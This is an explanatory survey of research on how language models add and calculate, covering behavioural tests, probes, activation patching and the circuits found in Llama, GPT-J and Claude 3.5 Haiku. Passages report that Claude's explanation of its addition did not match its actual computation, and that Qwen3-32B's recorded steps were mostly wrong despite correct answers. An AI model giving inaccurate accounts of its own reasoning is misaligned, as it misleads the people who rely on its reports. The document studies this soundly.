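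Another of Barman and colleagues' experiments more directly separates finding the right formula from calculating with it. They asked models to write a general formula, such as (a − b − c) × d, for each of 214 school word problems and then apply it to new numbers. Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula for 191 of the problems. For those 191, it got 181 answers right with everyday numbers, but only 90 when the largest quantity in each problem had 13 digits. The formulas were the same, so the failures came from the calculation.

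*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) describes a similar gap in comparing decimals. Claude Sonnet 4 explained the method correctly and worked through 9.90 and 9.11 as an example, but did not apply the method reliably.

Conversely, a model can give the right answer without following the rule it has written down. Barman and colleagues gave models an exact procedure for addition: add the last digits and the carry, put the resulting digit at the front of the answer, remove the last digits and repeat. The models had to record every step before giving the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums, while Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% to zero. The procedure did help Qwen3-32B on 35-digit sums, of which it got only 26% right when it answered directly.

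But the model's recorded steps were mostly wrong. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record. For 55900 + 40560, it removed the digits correctly at each step but wrote a 0 into the recorded answer every time, so its record ended at 100000. It then gave the correct answer, 96460. Across all lengths, the carries it recorded were right about half the time, no better than always writing the same value. The correct sums must have come from a calculation that the written steps did not show.

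### Telling a slip from a missing rule

If a model knows the rule and makes slips, it should fail differently from one that has learned patterns tied to familiar sums.

| Test | Knows the rule but slips | Has patterns tied to familiar sums |
|---|---|---|
| Longer numbers | Accuracy falls gradually | Accuracy collapses just past the longest training sums |
| Wrong answers | Near misses, mostly at hard columns | Errors depend on how common the numbers are |
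| Unfamiliar symbols | Short sums stay accurate once the mapping is clear | Even short sums fail |
| Repeated attempts | Most attempts are right | The same problems fail every time |

A sharp drop in accuracy on longer problems does not prove that a model failed to learn the rule. All 19 accuracy curves in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* fell faster than independent errors would cause, with a drop around a characteristic length that ranged from 7 to 344 depending on the model and task. Some of the curves come from the letter-replacement task, whose rule is trivial, so a sharp drop can come from a failure to keep applying a rule. It is stronger evidence of a missing rule when it falls exactly at a known training boundary, as in Barman and colleagues' experiment.

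Uneven accuracy across number lengths is also ambiguous. Yan and colleagues report that some models got worse at four to six digits and better again at eight to ten, and argue that no single rule would produce this pattern. But the way numbers are split into tokens could produce it, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.

Errors at hard columns could come from either slips or a faulty rule. Baeumel and colleagues propose that models look only one column ahead for a carry. Such a model would compute a function similar to quus, matching addition on most sums and differing from it on a definite set. Wen and colleagues instead propose random error in estimating the carry, which would put mistakes in the same columns.

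Repeating each question can distinguish a faulty rule from random slips, because a faulty rule gives the same wrong answer every time and random slips don't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, had eight reasoning models attempt addition and multiplication problems in base 7 and base 10, 32 times each. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once.

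Suppose two models both score 50% on the first attempt. One makes random errors on half its attempts at each problem, so it will almost certainly solve them all within 32 tries, while the other always solves the same half of the problems and will never solve the rest. Solving a problem at least once is a generous standard, though, because a model that guesses one digit of each answer would nearly always do so in 32 attempts. The share of correct attempts on each problem is a better measure, since the guesser would be right only about one time in ten.

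## What happens inside a model when it adds

Asking a model the same question many times can separate a random slip from a faulty rule, but it doesn't show how the model gets its answers. Researchers who have the model's weights can study this directly by recording and changing any intermediate number it computes.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3-8B). In each layer, attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and neurons respond to patterns in the information that reaches them. The numbers these parts produce for a given prompt are the model's activations. The model predicts the answer to "226 − 68 =" from the activations at the equals sign, so the attention heads first have to bring information about both operands there.

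Researchers can study activations by training a simple classifier, known as a probe, to predict some quantity from them, such as whether a column carries, and then testing it on new problems. In *Addition in Four Movements*, probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct began to detect the carries in three-digit sums around layer 14 and were nearly always right by layer 19.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses the quantity the probe detects, because the probe may do part of the calculation. A typical probe compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. If the activations hold the sizes of both units digits, that is enough to detect a carry, even if the model never computes the carry.

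To find out what the model uses, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer. They may switch off a group of neurons, or run the model on two problems and copy some activations from one run into the other, which is called activation patching. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes probing as a way to find correlations and patching as a way to make definitive causal claims. "Definitive" is a little strong, because removing enough neurons will spoil any answer. A convincing experiment also shows that the answer changed in the predicted way, or that an equally large random change to the activations had less effect.

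*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found that probes could read carries from Olmo-3-7B's activations, but changing the activations rarely produced the predicted answer. The study tested this on 64 pairs of problems in which flipping one incoming carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer for 8 pairs in the finished model and for 1 in a version from an earlier training stage. Copying the activations directly never produced it. The model may still use carries, since these methods could have missed the place or form in which it holds them.

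### Many neurons with simple patterns

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used both reading and patching on four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models answered bare problems in all four operations, with numbers that fit in one token (0 to 1,000 for Llama). The researchers used only problems that a model got right to locate the parts of it responsible for arithmetic.

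In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the operands to the equals sign, and neurons in the second half of the layers produced the answer. When researchers replaced the activations of everything outside this circuit with average values, the circuit kept 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a simple pattern. One neuron is active in subtraction when the answer is between 150 and 180. Others respond when the first operand is even or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division by 5.

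Each neuron slightly raises the score of every answer that fits its pattern, and the model outputs the answer with the highest total, so no single neuron has to contain the answer. For 226 − 68 = 158, suppose one group of neurons boosts answers from 150 to 180, another boosts even answers, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three patterns, and a fourth group that boosts answers from 140 to 165 would single out 158.

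Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that fit that type's pattern, and by less on other problems. The researchers also compared 50 problems the model got right with 50 it got wrong. On average, more neurons matched the problems it got wrong, but those neurons promoted the correct answer slightly less strongly. The errors therefore seem to come from imprecise patterns rather than from too few of them.

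Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models add using a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. They acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so their list may reflect patterns that people find easy to recognize.

### Numbers on a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more regular structure in the same kind of model. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

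In these models, the activations for a number a closely follow a combination of nine quantities: a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock with T hours. The linear term a stretches each circle into a helix. To add b, the model would turn each clock forward by b hours.

| Hours on the clock | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position of the sum | Angle between neighbouring numbers |
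|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

The 100-hour clock would be enough on its own if the model could read it perfectly. But 95 and 94 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could make the model confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the two-hour clock, so they are easier to tell apart there.

The researchers tested this by replacing GPT-J's real activations for an operand with the nine-quantity approximation. They measured how much each set of activations raised the score of the correct answer when patched into the model. The effect was 8.34 for the real activations, 7.21 for the approximation and 6.13 for a general-purpose compression of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

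In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation that builds the sum's helix, but they suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. They found weaker evidence for this method in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

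In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) strengthen the evidence for Llama. They found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of that layer, that matter greatly for adding numbers from 1 to 100. Switching them off cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model shifted towards neighbouring wrong answers. A similar signal might explain why some models' wrong products are still correctly odd or even.

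Llama uses the same neurons to work out dates and times. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied this internal sum into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60% of cases. A 100-hour clock would explain the extra hundred, because 14 and 114 are at the same position on it.

### 36 + 59 by two paths

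In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that newer ones have since replaced. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for the model out of 30 million units that are easier to interpret, called features. For 36 + 59, they traced which features led to the answer and found two parallel paths.

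| Path | Features along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | Add something near 57; something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 9; a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The closest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the paths together point to 95. In the school method, the 1 carried from 6 + 9 raises the tens digit from 8 to 9. Here the estimate determines the tens digit, so no step has to carry a 1.

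A simplified version shows how such a method can answer a sum that the model was not trained on. Suppose a model has memorized the 100 sums of two single digits and the 441 sums of two multiples of 5 from 0 to 100. To add 36 and 59, it rounds them to 35 and 60, retrieves their sum, 95, and retrieves the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 95 that ends in 5 is 95, so that is its answer. Rounding to a multiple of 5 changes each operand by at most 2, so the estimate is always within 4 of the true sum, and the nearest number with the right last digit is always correct. These 541 facts are enough to answer all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, about 95% of which are not among the facts.

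A less precise estimate makes the method unreliable, because the answer is wrong by 10 once the estimate is off by more than 5. If the estimate's errors followed a bell curve, this would happen about 1% of the time with a standard deviation of 2 and about 10% of the time with a standard deviation of 3.

The Anthropic team also changed the activations for 36 + 59. When they suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is close to the correct 95 but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas 6 + 6 would suggest 92, so the results only partly fit the theory.

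The strongest evidence against the idea that the model stores sums comes from text with no written addition. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end time of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted 38 to 39 minutes. The next number in the table was 45. The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the publication year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped this feature for the one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

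Claude was asked how it got 95, and its explanation was wrong. The explanation described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the researchers found that the model had used the same two paths as before. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they published are among the successes. Their diagrams also leave out much of what the model does.

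### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

In the two-path account, the tens digit comes from an estimate. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, argue instead that models have a separate group of neurons for each digit position. They tested three open models that read a three-digit number as a single token, and Gemma 2 9B, which reads each digit as a separate token.

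They ran a model on 347 + 231 = 578 and on 261 + 512 = 773, then copied only the units neurons from the second problem into the first. If the digit positions are independent, the first answer should change from 578 to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the predicted answer, over 200 pairs of additions per model.

| Model | Units, % | Tens, % | Hundreds, % |
|---|---|---|---|
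| Llama 3 8B | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |

In subtraction, the rates ran from 7.5% to 64%. Each figure comes from the best of seven cut-offs for choosing the neurons, so the rates are somewhat inflated. The groups are also large, together containing about 60% of the neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed. Still, the changes mostly affected the intended digit, which a general disruption would not do.

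None of these problems involved carries. In another test on Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the units neurons from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. If this had also copied the carry, the answer would have moved towards 582. It mostly moved towards 572, so the model seems to handle carries outside these neurons.

Nobody has yet found that mechanism in a large language model. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* notes that most studies of addition circuits leave out problems with carries, and that none has found a part of a model that changes one digit and also updates the carry correctly. Wen and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's next digit by shifting its carry signal, but that is a weaker result than changing a whole answer correctly.

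These accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could at once follow one of Nikankin's simple patterns, be part of a ten-hour clock and belong to the units group. Baeumel and colleagues found neurons with simple patterns like this in the groups one would expect. For example, a neuron for even answers was in the units group, and a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They suggest that the simple patterns may be fragments of digit circuits.

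Researchers disagree about how organized the computation is. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe an algorithm, while Nikankin and colleagues see many separate rules that together produce the right answer. Resolving this would take evidence about the step that combines the operands, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. A network can learn an exact method. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small one on addition and verified how it worked, including in rare cases. No one has done this for addition in a general language model.

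### Reasoning or recall

Claude 3.5 Haiku recalls that 6 + 9 ends in 5 and combines this with an estimate of the sum, so it can answer problems it may not have seen. This method is general because the same parts serve many different additions, but unreliable because the answer depends on imprecise signals adding up correctly. These findings don't support classifying the model's addition as simply reasoning or recall.

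A model that can add in one format may not use the same computation in another. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested 13 open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on sums and differences of two or three numbers with two or three digits each. The median model got 87.4% right when the problems were written in digits, 36.4% when they were written in English words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals", and 6.8% when they were written in Italian.

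The researchers identified the 1% of units that mattered most for each model's answers to problems written in digits. When a model made little use of these units on a problem written in words, it almost always got the problem wrong. Heavier use made a correct answer more likely but didn't guarantee it. Some failures on altered problems may therefore occur because a model that can add doesn't apply that ability to an unfamiliar format. The study doesn't show what calculation the units perform.

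The evidence is also mostly about short numbers. GPT-J represents numbers above 99 differently from those below, so its clocks for two-digit sums may not carry over to longer ones. The simple two-path method doesn't extend far either, since for a sum near 100,000 the estimate would have to be accurate to within 0.005%. A model that splits long numbers into three-digit tokens can avoid needing such a precise estimate by adding one group at a time. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), each answer token is then a sum modulo 1,000, and small models trained on such problems develop circular representations of numbers. But each group still needs the correct carry from the groups to its right.

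Wen and colleagues studied sums of ten-digit numbers, but in small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. No published study seems to trace a complete sum of 20 or more digits through a large model, and outside researchers cannot inspect the weights of the strongest late-2026 models.
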